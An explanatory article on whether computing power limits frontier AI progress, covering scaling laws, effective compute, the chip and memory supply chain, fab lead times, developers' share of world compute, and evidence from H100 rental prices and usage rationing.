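# Computing power as a limit on frontier AI, and whether advance hardware commitments make progress more predictable

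## What does it mean to say that compute limits frontier AI?

Compute is the computing power available for AI work. It comes from specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, depend on these chips at every stage, from early experiments to answering customers' questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the few other companies that build such models now use hundreds of thousands of chips. One manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all of the leading AI chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said that they want more chips than they can get.

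Many people conclude from this that compute limits AI progress. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "limits" and which kind of progress they have in mind.

### A test for a binding constraint

An input is a binding constraint on an output if one more unit of the input, with everything else held fixed, would raise the output. Suppose a bakery has two ovens and one baker. If the baker can only keep one oven full, a third oven adds no bread, and the baker is the binding constraint. If she fills both ovens and then has to wait for the loaves, the ovens are the binding constraint, because another oven would add bread but another baker wouldn't. Let output Y depend on compute C, research labour L and data D. Compute binds if ∂Y/∂C, the change in Y per extra unit of C with L and D held fixed, is greater than zero.

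The test is easy to misapply. It requires a specified output, since the same chips can be scarce for one purpose and plentiful for another. More than one input can also limit output at once. In a busy bakery, an extra oven and an extra worker might each add some loaves, so evidence that chips are a limit doesn't show that they are the only one. A limiting input need not be a hard ceiling, because the test holds the other inputs fixed, while real companies can change how they work. A baker short of ovens can learn to pack them better. Strong demand for chips is also weak evidence that they limit model quality. A company that pays for more chips presumably expects them to raise something it values, but that may be next quarter's revenue and have little to do with the quality of its next model.

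### Training runs, research and users

Before going public in 2026, Anthropic told investors that its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models" depends on access to growing quantities of specialised compute, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). This statement combines at least three claims: that compute limits how large a training run a developer can do, how fast research goes, and how many users the developer can serve. These claims need separate tests because each concerns a different output.

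The final training run is the computation, weeks or months long, that produces a finished model. Compute limits its size if a developer with more chips, but the same staff and methods, would do a bigger run and get a better model. In the research before that run, staff test changes to the model's design, training data mix and training settings, mostly on smaller models, and rehearse the final run before paying for it. The output of research is useful findings per month, and extra chips raise it only if researchers have ideas they lack the chips to test. Inference is running a trained model to answer requests, and its output is the number of requests answered.

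Final training runs take up a smaller share of compute spending than one might guess. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of investor documents that OpenAI's 2024 spending on cloud compute was about $5 billion for research and development, including training, and $1.8 billion for inference. The documents date from September of that year, so the last quarter is a projection, and part of the $5 billion rests on Epoch's guess at how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. Epoch also estimates that training GPT-4.5, one of the big runs of the period, took between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Seventy thousand chips for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $400 million, or 8% of the research and development bill. With all three figures at the high end, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, which is still under a quarter.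 Most of the money probably went on experiments, other models and runs that never led to a release. If OpenAI was short of chips in 2024, the shortage may well have limited the number of ideas its staff could try more than the size of its biggest model.

Epoch AI estimates a similar split in Anthropic's 2025 compute spending, with $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference.

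The claim about users has the clearest evidence. In late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models began to hit five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes, and the company told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limits faster at peak hours. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the policy researcher Lennart Heim explains that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute. Rationing of this kind easily passes the test, since more chips would have answered more requests. It doesn't show that Anthropic's research had slowed, but research and customers draw on the same pool of chips, and Heim describes the companies as constantly trading one use against the other. A surge in customer demand can therefore leave researchers short of compute unless the company rations its customers.

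### Counting compute

People count compute in operations, in chips or in electric power, and the conversions are rougher than the neat figures suggest.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Manufacturers rate a chip by its FLOP per second. A training run has a total, which is the number of chips times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they really deliver (the utilisation), times the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

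100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Utilisation falls well short of 100% largely because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. The figure of 10^15 is for 16-bit numbers, and halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. At 8 bits, the H100's rated peak is 1.979 × 10^15, so the same chips over the same 90 days could do about 6 × 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation.

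Most developers own or rent a mixture of chips, and the H100-equivalent reduces the mixture to one number. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit is based on peak arithmetic speed, it is a poor guide to some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity for running AI agents, models that work through many steps on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

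Companies often state their computing capacity in gigawatts, which are hard to convert into computing power because newer chips do more with each watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. Nvidia's later GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s. A gigawatt therefore powers about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1.2 million H100s. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert that into chips, Epoch had to estimate which generations OpenAI was renting and whether the figure covered only computing equipment or also cooling and the rest of the building. The result was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Forecasts based on contracts stated in gigawatts have the same kind of uncertainty.

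By these measures, the 100,000 chips in the worked example draw about 145 megawatts and make up about 6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and could finish the run in six days at the same utilisation. A developer with that many chips could clearly do a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but would have to give up whatever other work the chips would have done in that time.

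### Where the idea came from

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) names algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI progress, and measures compute because it is the easiest to count. OpenAI used much the same multiplication as above, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three. Training AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, took two gaming GPUs five to six days, which at 33% utilisation comes to about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. By late 2017 the largest run, for the Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Compute in the largest runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

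The same document lists important results that needed very little compute. One is the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, which came out the same year as AlphaGo Zero and used only about fifteen times as much compute as AlexNet. That count covers the published training run, not any experiments that led up to it. So even the data first used to argue that compute drives progress include a large exception.

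Many readers took the trend as a sign that extremely capable systems were close. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a December 2018 reply, objected that the data could equally support the opposite conclusion. If a year of progress took ten times more compute than the year before, each unit of compute contributed less progress than people had thought, and progress would slow once budgets stopped growing at that pace.

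*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the most famous statement of the case for compute. It argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were constant, which tempts them to build human knowledge into their systems, but far more computation becomes available within a few years. Sutton's explanation was the falling cost of computing, which accounts for only part of the recent growth in training compute. According to Epoch's trend figures, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Budgets therefore have to grow more than threefold a year to cover the difference. In 2018, OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars.

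### The scaling law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI turned the general observation into an equation. They trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. A common form of the law is

loss = floor + a × C^(−α).

The loss here is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Some researchers report perplexity, which is the exponential of this loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. C is the training compute in FLOP. The floor is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because no model can predict text perfectly. Developers fit the constants a and α to a series of small runs.

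A developer who knows those constants can estimate how well a very large model will predict text before paying to train it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, still recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, the returns diminish steeply. With α at 0.05, close to the 2020 estimate, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the gap between the loss and the floor, and halving the gap takes about a million times the compute. If the law holds, compute always limits how low the loss from a training run can go, because more compute always lowers it. The reduction may be very small, so the useful question is how large it would be.

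The law relates compute only to how well a model predicts text, so claims about solving problems or writing software need separate evidence. It also does not cover anything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer rewards a model for good results.

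The law also assumes a fixed recipe. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If a and α are fixed and compute grows at a steady rate, the formula gives a curve that flattens over time, so it can't produce this acceleration. Either OpenAI's training compute jumped, its recipe improved, or both, and a chart of loss against date can't show which.

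### Effective compute

Researchers use effective compute to account for improved methods and training data. If a new method or better training data lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute, each FLOP is as effective as three were before. This multiple, A, measures algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI gives the standard definition of effective compute as A × C, which replaces C in the scaling law.

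Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, so their growth factors multiply too. If a developer's physical compute grows fourfold in a year and its efficiency threefold, its effective compute grows twelvefold, or 144-fold over two such years. Without any new chips, effective compute would still grow threefold a year if efficiency kept improving at the same rate.

That proviso matters a great deal. The formula treats algorithms and chips as perfect substitutes, since doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, but it leaves out where A comes from. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which require chips. Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones, in which case A itself depends on C and the two can't be multiplied as independent factors. So people who agree on every definition here can still disagree about what would happen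 if the supply of new chips stopped. Some expect better algorithms, better data and more research labour (increasingly from AI systems) to sustain progress at close to its present speed. Others expect progress from these sources to slow too, because researchers couldn't run enough experiments.

A separate dispute is whether hardware commitments make progress more predictable. Developers now order capacity years ahead. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments to future compute and infrastructure at between $542 billion and $567 billion, under agreements lasting one to twenty years. If compute limits progress, and the compute for 2028 is already under contract, it seems that an outsider who reads the contracts should be able to predict something about the models of 2028. Sceptics reply that the chips may come late or go to customers instead of researchers, and that even a perfect forecast of compute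 (C) leaves efficiency (A) unknown. A writer in Epoch AI's newsletter offers a personal best guess that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Over two years, the two ends of that range lead to levels of effective compute that differ by a factor of more than 600.

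## What limits how fast a developer can add compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cloud companies buy chips from designers such as Nvidia or design their own, and nearly all of these designers rely on TSMC to make the chips. So even a developer with enough money to double its compute can do so only if several other companies have already built the factories, data centres and power supply that the new chips require.

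### From silicon to a running data centre

Chipmaking starts with wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon typically 300 mm across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A fabrication plant, or fab, builds circuits on each wafer, and a finished wafer yields many logic dies, the parts of a chip that do the arithmetic. The industry labels each process generation in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. TSMC's 3 nm process is under the most strain because Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7 depend on it, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank.

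A logic die gets its data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies stacked so that data can move in and out very fast. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, and each new generation of AI chip carries more of it. Memory makers used to fit more data on each wafer every year, but CNAS reports that this improvement has stalled over the past decade, so making more memory now requires more fabs. Memory for phones and laptops comes from the same limited supply of wafers, and some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025.

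TSMC then joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The finished chips go into a data centre, which needs cooling, networking and a lot of electricity. xAI's first Colossus site drew about 300 megawatts, and a site ten times its size would hold over a million chips and need more than a gigawatt. The largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build.

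### Why the tightest stage sets the total

Extra ovens and extra workers might each help a busy bakery. The stages of the chip supply chain are less forgiving, because a chip without memory does no useful work however many spare wafers there are. If each stage is measured by the number of chips it can support, then

usable capacity = min(wafers, memory, packaging, data-centre space, power).

Suppose that in some year the industry has wafers for 10 million AI chips, memory for 9 million, packaging for 11 million, data-centre space for 12 million and power for 8 million. It can run 8 million new chips, and more wafers would not raise that number. If utilities then supply power for 2 million more, the total rises by only 1 million, because memory becomes the limit.

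The main bottleneck seems to have moved twice since ChatGPT's release. According to CNAS, packaging was the main limit on chip production in 2023. TSMC greatly expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity, and in 2024 and 2025 companies most often lacked power for their data centres. In 2026 chips became the bottleneck again, this time because logic wafers and memory were in short supply.

The formula describes the whole industry, but an individual company may be short of something else. Microsoft named energy as its main concern in late 2025, months before OpenAI executives said their constraint had shifted from power to chips. A power shortage can also help cause a chip shortage a few years later, because companies that expect to run short of power order fewer chips, and chipmakers then build less capacity.

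The supply available to AI companies at each stage can also expand somewhat, because fabs serve other customers too. Phone makers historically used a much larger share of advanced wafers than AI companies did, and AI companies could get more by outbidding them. This source of extra supply is running out, because output of AI compute has been growing more than threefold a year and is approaching TSMC's full capacity on some production lines.

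### Which stage is tightest in late 2026?

A shortage of logic wafers probably limits how fast a developer can add compute. In June 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters that demand had outstripped what the company could supply, as Wang reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026). On 4 December, Wei joked to an audience of customers in Arizona that he had no more wafers to give them, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, replied that she couldn't leave the stage without asking for some, according to 凤凰网's *台积电美国第五座晶圆厂奠基* (2026), a Chinese news report.

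Remarks like these are weak evidence by themselves, because sellers lose little by giving an impression of scarcity and buyers have good reason to press for more supply. CNAS relies heavily on them, with a long appendix of quotations from executives, and its case for keeping chips from China is stronger the scarcer the chips are. The companies' actions are more convincing. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at around 70% of capacity in early 2025 but have run near or above 100% since late that year, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. It reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom. Customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028, and they had booked all the capacity of a planned fourth Arizona fab before construction began. When sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, for which it had confirmed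 orders.

Memory is a close second and may well be the tighter limit for some buyers. Epoch AI thought that HBM was perhaps the most binding constraint in late 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer named memory as the bottleneck in March 2026, and the head of SK Hynix has said that the shortage could last until 2030. Packaging shortages have eased but not ended. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly for lack of CoWoS capacity. In April Wei expected supply to meet demand in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) says wafers and packaging will probably stay tight through 2028, and also reports shortages of optical components and circuit boards.

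Despite the shortage, chip output is still growing very quickly, though more slowly than buyers would like. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Because the newer chips were more powerful, the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of all the AI compute that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

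### Why chipmakers are slow to expand

A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes more than five years to develop a new process, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. TSMC can add capacity more quickly for a process it already has, and it is building three more 3 nm fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. It is also converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work and getting more wafers out of existing plants, which is quicker than building fabs but can add only a limited amount of capacity.

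TSMC and the memory makers were also slow to start expanding, which construction time doesn't explain. Spending on AI chips soared after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, yet CNAS finds that capital spending by TSMC and the big memory makers was lower in both 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. The memory makers were losing money at the time, and the whole industry had just been through a cycle of shortage and overcapacity. Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics companies cancelled chip orders because they expected a slump. When demand recovered, chipmakers had already given the capacity to other customers, and the shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Buyers then ordered more than they needed to be sure of getting enough. Chipmakers expanded to meet those orders and ended up with idle capacity and heavy losses.

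Double-ordering misleads a manufacturer about demand. If a buyer needs 100 chips but expects to receive only half of any order, it orders 200. The manufacturer can't tell from its order book alone whether the buyer really wants 200, and if it takes the order at face value, it builds twice the capacity the buyer needs. Once the new capacity opens, the buyer no longer has to inflate its orders, so they fall back to 100 just as supply peaks.

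Memory makers have suffered most from such cycles. The number of significant producers has fallen from more than twenty in the 1990s to three, and the survivors are cautious as a result. TSMC is also cautious. Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, and TSMC reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even where AI companies would pay more. It also checks that orders are genuine by talking to its customers' customers, mostly the cloud companies that will run the chips.

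By mid-2026 TSMC was much more confident. It raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 70% to 80% going to advanced processes. It added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, and said it was building 13 plants in Taiwan. But Wei told analysts that the Arizona schedule would depend on the market, so TSMC could still slow down.

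TSMC's chief financial officer said on the same call that he foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion plans. At the December ceremony, Wei jokingly blamed the shortage on the toolmakers ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research (TechSpot, *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML*, 2026). If he was partly serious, TSMC's expansion now depends more on how fast its suppliers can build machines than on its willingness to spend.

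### Do longer lead times slow the developers down?

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that such delays would soon slow the growth of developers' compute. Because returns on AI investment are very uncertain, investors will probably scale up in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, rather than put in a thousand times more money at once. That lets them see what the resulting products earn before they pay for the next stage. Each stage also takes longer than the last, because larger projects depend on slower kinds of construction.

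| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

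From these estimates Epoch derived a rule of thumb that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. It applied the rule to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach a trillion-dollar cluster, about 67 times as large, in a little over five years, around 2030. The longer lead times delay the date to around 2035.

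The size of this delay depends a lot on how one applies the rule. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is less than two tenfold steps, so adding one year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. Epoch gets about five years because it lets the delays accumulate as the scale grows, though it says the effect of each step could be half what it assumed. xAI built Colossus, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days when one to two years was typical, and Epoch acknowledges that there is little evidence on how far extra money can shorten such projects. Epoch's argument also concerns a developer's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share.

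The slowdown had not reached the two largest independent developers by late 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, both well above the 2.2-fold baseline from which the lead-time forecast expected growth to decline. Spending is an imperfect measure, since rental prices have risen and newer chips do more work per dollar, but figures for electric power are similar. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. With the improvement in chips, that would again roughly quadruple OpenAI's computing power in a year.

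One of the two main reasons the forecast has done badly so far is that investors didn't have to wait for a new cluster to see returns. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, from products it was already selling. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

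The other reason is that a developer can skip even a very long lead time by renting capacity, if someone else started building it early enough and is willing to give it up. In the lead-time table, a developer outgrows rented chips at about $30 million, but in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. xAI had already spent the time needed to build those sites.

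The lead-time argument has held up much better for chipmakers. TSMC and the memory makers waited for proof of demand before they invested, and their new fabs will take years to open. So far these delays have mostly limited the world's supply of chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic have kept growing by taking a larger share of it. They can keep growing this way only while other users still have a large share.

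### Headroom

Headroom is the part of the world's AI compute that the leading developers don't yet use. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI had around 1.7 million and Anthropic probably a little over 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies together used 15% to 20% of the operating total. With xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta included, the share was probably still below half. The remaining chips ran systems such as social media recommendations, smaller companies' language models, image generators and biology models.

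These shares are uncertain, mainly because Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips between frontier AI and everything else. The later estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* range from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind, so DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI.

The share of a developer that grows faster than the world rises by the ratio of the two growth rates. In Epoch's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is then

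share = 20% × (4/3)^t.

The share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. These times depend quite heavily on how fast world supply grows. The stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, but Epoch AI more recently put a year's growth in capacity at 2.6-fold. If supply grows 2.6-fold a year instead of threefold, the share doubles in about 1.6 years and reaches 80% in a little over three.

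This decline from 3 to 2.6 could happen without any slowdown in chipmaking. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, or growing roughly 2.5-fold a year. When additions grow at a steady rate, the total stock's growth gradually settles at that rate, so a stock that had been tripling each year should slow to about 2.5-fold growth.

A share of 80% is hard to imagine. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta need compute for their own frontier labs and for the search and advertising businesses that earn most of their money. If OpenAI and Anthropic could get no more than half of the world's compute, under the same formula they would reach that limit in early 2029 if the world's compute triples every year, or in early 2028 if it grows 2.6-fold a year.

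After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI expects that spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. This spending already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Epoch thinks further doublings would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

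Progress could continue after the headroom runs out, since developers would still add chips every year and could train new models on the chips they already had. But growing 2.6-fold a year for three years would multiply a developer's compute by about 18, compared with 64 if it grew fourfold a year. How fast supply is growing by then will depend partly on what chipmakers decide now, because a fab that TSMC starts at the end of 2026 would probably open between late 2028 and late 2030.

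## What is the evidence that chips limit the pace of progress?

A chip shortage shows that developers want more chips than they can get, but not that more chips would bring better models sooner. The cleanest test, which nobody will run, would be to double the chips of half the frontier developers, picked at random, and compare what each half released over the next two years. The available evidence comes from the rental prices of old chips, the service that developers refuse to paying customers, how they divide chips between research and users, and the record of developers with far more or far fewer chips than their rivals. The evidence is strong that chips limit service to users, moderate that they limit research, and weakest that they limit the size of training runs.

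### The price of an old chip

An old chip normally rents for less every year because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. The rental price of Nvidia's H100, which came into wide use in 2023, followed this pattern until late 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price then rose by 38% in five months. Most of the market had expected it to fall further as data centres installed Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers each month about one-year contracts.

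Figures for later in 2026 come from other measures. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives the hourly cloud rate on Ornn, a compute-trading platform. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares an index of actual transactions with providers' advertised rates.

| Date | Measure | H100 price per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
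| 2023 | One-year contract | About $3 | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | One-year contract | Low $2s | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| Early August 2026 | Hourly cloud rate | $2.69 | 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | Hourly cloud rate | $3.28 | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Transactions | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised rates (median) | $3.53 | EconoTimes |

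These rows don't form a single series. Advertised rates in October were 29% above what buyers paid, and the Ornn rate ranged from the mid-$2s to more than $3 within 30 days. CNAS wrote in May that the H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figure of $3 for 2023. The safer conclusion is that the H100 rented for much more in 2026 than in late 2025, even though its price should have been falling as it aged.

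Other old chips also kept their value. CoreWeave, a cloud company, signed a contract running into 2029 for A100 chips, a design from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. In November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, as 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reported. Nvidia benefits from reports of strong demand, and "up to" gives only the largest increase. In March, SemiAnalysis had seen customers renew at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, which is less dramatic but still unusual for ageing hardware.

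NVIDIA sold 110% more data-centre equipment by value in its third fiscal quarter of 2027, which ended in October 2026, than a year earlier. Rents rose even though supply was growing, so rising demand must explain most of the increase. Supply might have grown faster if server makers hadn't responded to expensive memory by raising their prices more than their costs had risen. SemiAnalysis reports that some operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters.

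Most of that demand seems to have come from people using models. SemiAnalysis attributes the surge to image and video generation and, above all, agents that work through long tasks. The investor Tunguz found that the rental price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks of spring 2026, and that every major model release since September 2025 coincided with a price jump or came just before one. If training drove prices, they should have jumped in the months before a release, while the developer was still building the model. Kress also pointed to growing usage. The price of a token, the small unit of text by which providers bill, had fallen by nearly 60% since May, and the number of tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, had grown 35-fold in a year.

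The one-year rental price is also a poor guide to frontier developers' access to compute, because they mostly sign four- or five-year leases for clusters of 50 megawatts or more. SemiAnalysis regards the one-year market as one where other customers compete for the remaining chips, although frontier developers have recently rented extra chips there and renewed old leases that would otherwise have returned chips to the market. The H100 price is therefore good evidence that compute limits serving, but it is little help in judging whether compute limits frontier research, except that it shows experiments cost more for anyone without a long lease. Academic researchers probably suffer most. CNAS notes that Congress approved $30 million for the public programme that gives researchers access to AI computing, in a year when the big cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion.

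A contract between two frontier developers is more informative. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month, according to Epoch AI, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. If the chips are Blackwells, as Epoch presumes, they equal about 280,000 H100s, and the price is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. Epoch estimates the equivalent price in Meta's long cloud contracts of 2025 at $1.20 to $1.50. Some of the difference may be a premium for getting the chips at once. Even so, Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, and it was willing to pay around three times the previous year's price for more. It isn't clear from the contract whether Google will use the chips for its researchers, its users or its cloud customers.

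The shortage may have begun to ease at the very end of the year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* think some startups reserved too much capacity. In the last week of November, the rental price of the B300, the most expensive Blackwell chip, fell 5.7%, while the B200 rose 4.7% and the H100 and H200 also gained, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Subletting alone is weak evidence of a surplus, since SemiAnalysis saw renters subletting their clusters in March and took it as a sign of scarcity. If rents fall for several months, though, the best price evidence for a shortage will cover only about a year.

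### Turning customers away

In addition to the usage limits of March 2026, Anthropic rationed compute by stopping some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI went further and began to close Sora, its video generator, at a time when its coding assistant, Codex, had reached four million developers a week. Albergotti (2026) reports in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that OpenAI shut Sora to use the compute elsewhere.

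Usage limits are imperfect evidence of a chip shortage, because some of the rationing comes from how companies charge. A subscriber who pays $20 a month pays nothing extra for one more request, so heavy users will ask for more than the provider can afford to give at almost any level of supply. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that earlier internet services could charge a flat rate because a heavy user cost them little more than a light one. He expects prices to rise eventually, and thinks companies have so far preferred limits because they let everyone try the product. The Sora closure is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a whole product. But a compute shortage is also a more flattering reason to close a product than lack of interest, and both may have played a part.

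Usage limits are even weaker evidence that research is short of chips. Anthropic's limits were tightest at peak hours. Heim points out that user demand is highest when people are awake, while training runs around the clock. A developer could therefore run short of chips every afternoon and still have plenty for its researchers at night.

Still, rationing affects the capability that customers get, because current models do better on hard problems when they compute for longer before answering. A few weeks before the limits, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code said that the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Heim adds that Anthropic began to give users a smaller model by default, and that ChatGPT automatically determines whether to use more computing on a question. A company's best model can therefore be better than what most of its customers get, and the difference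 depends partly on the company's supply of chips.

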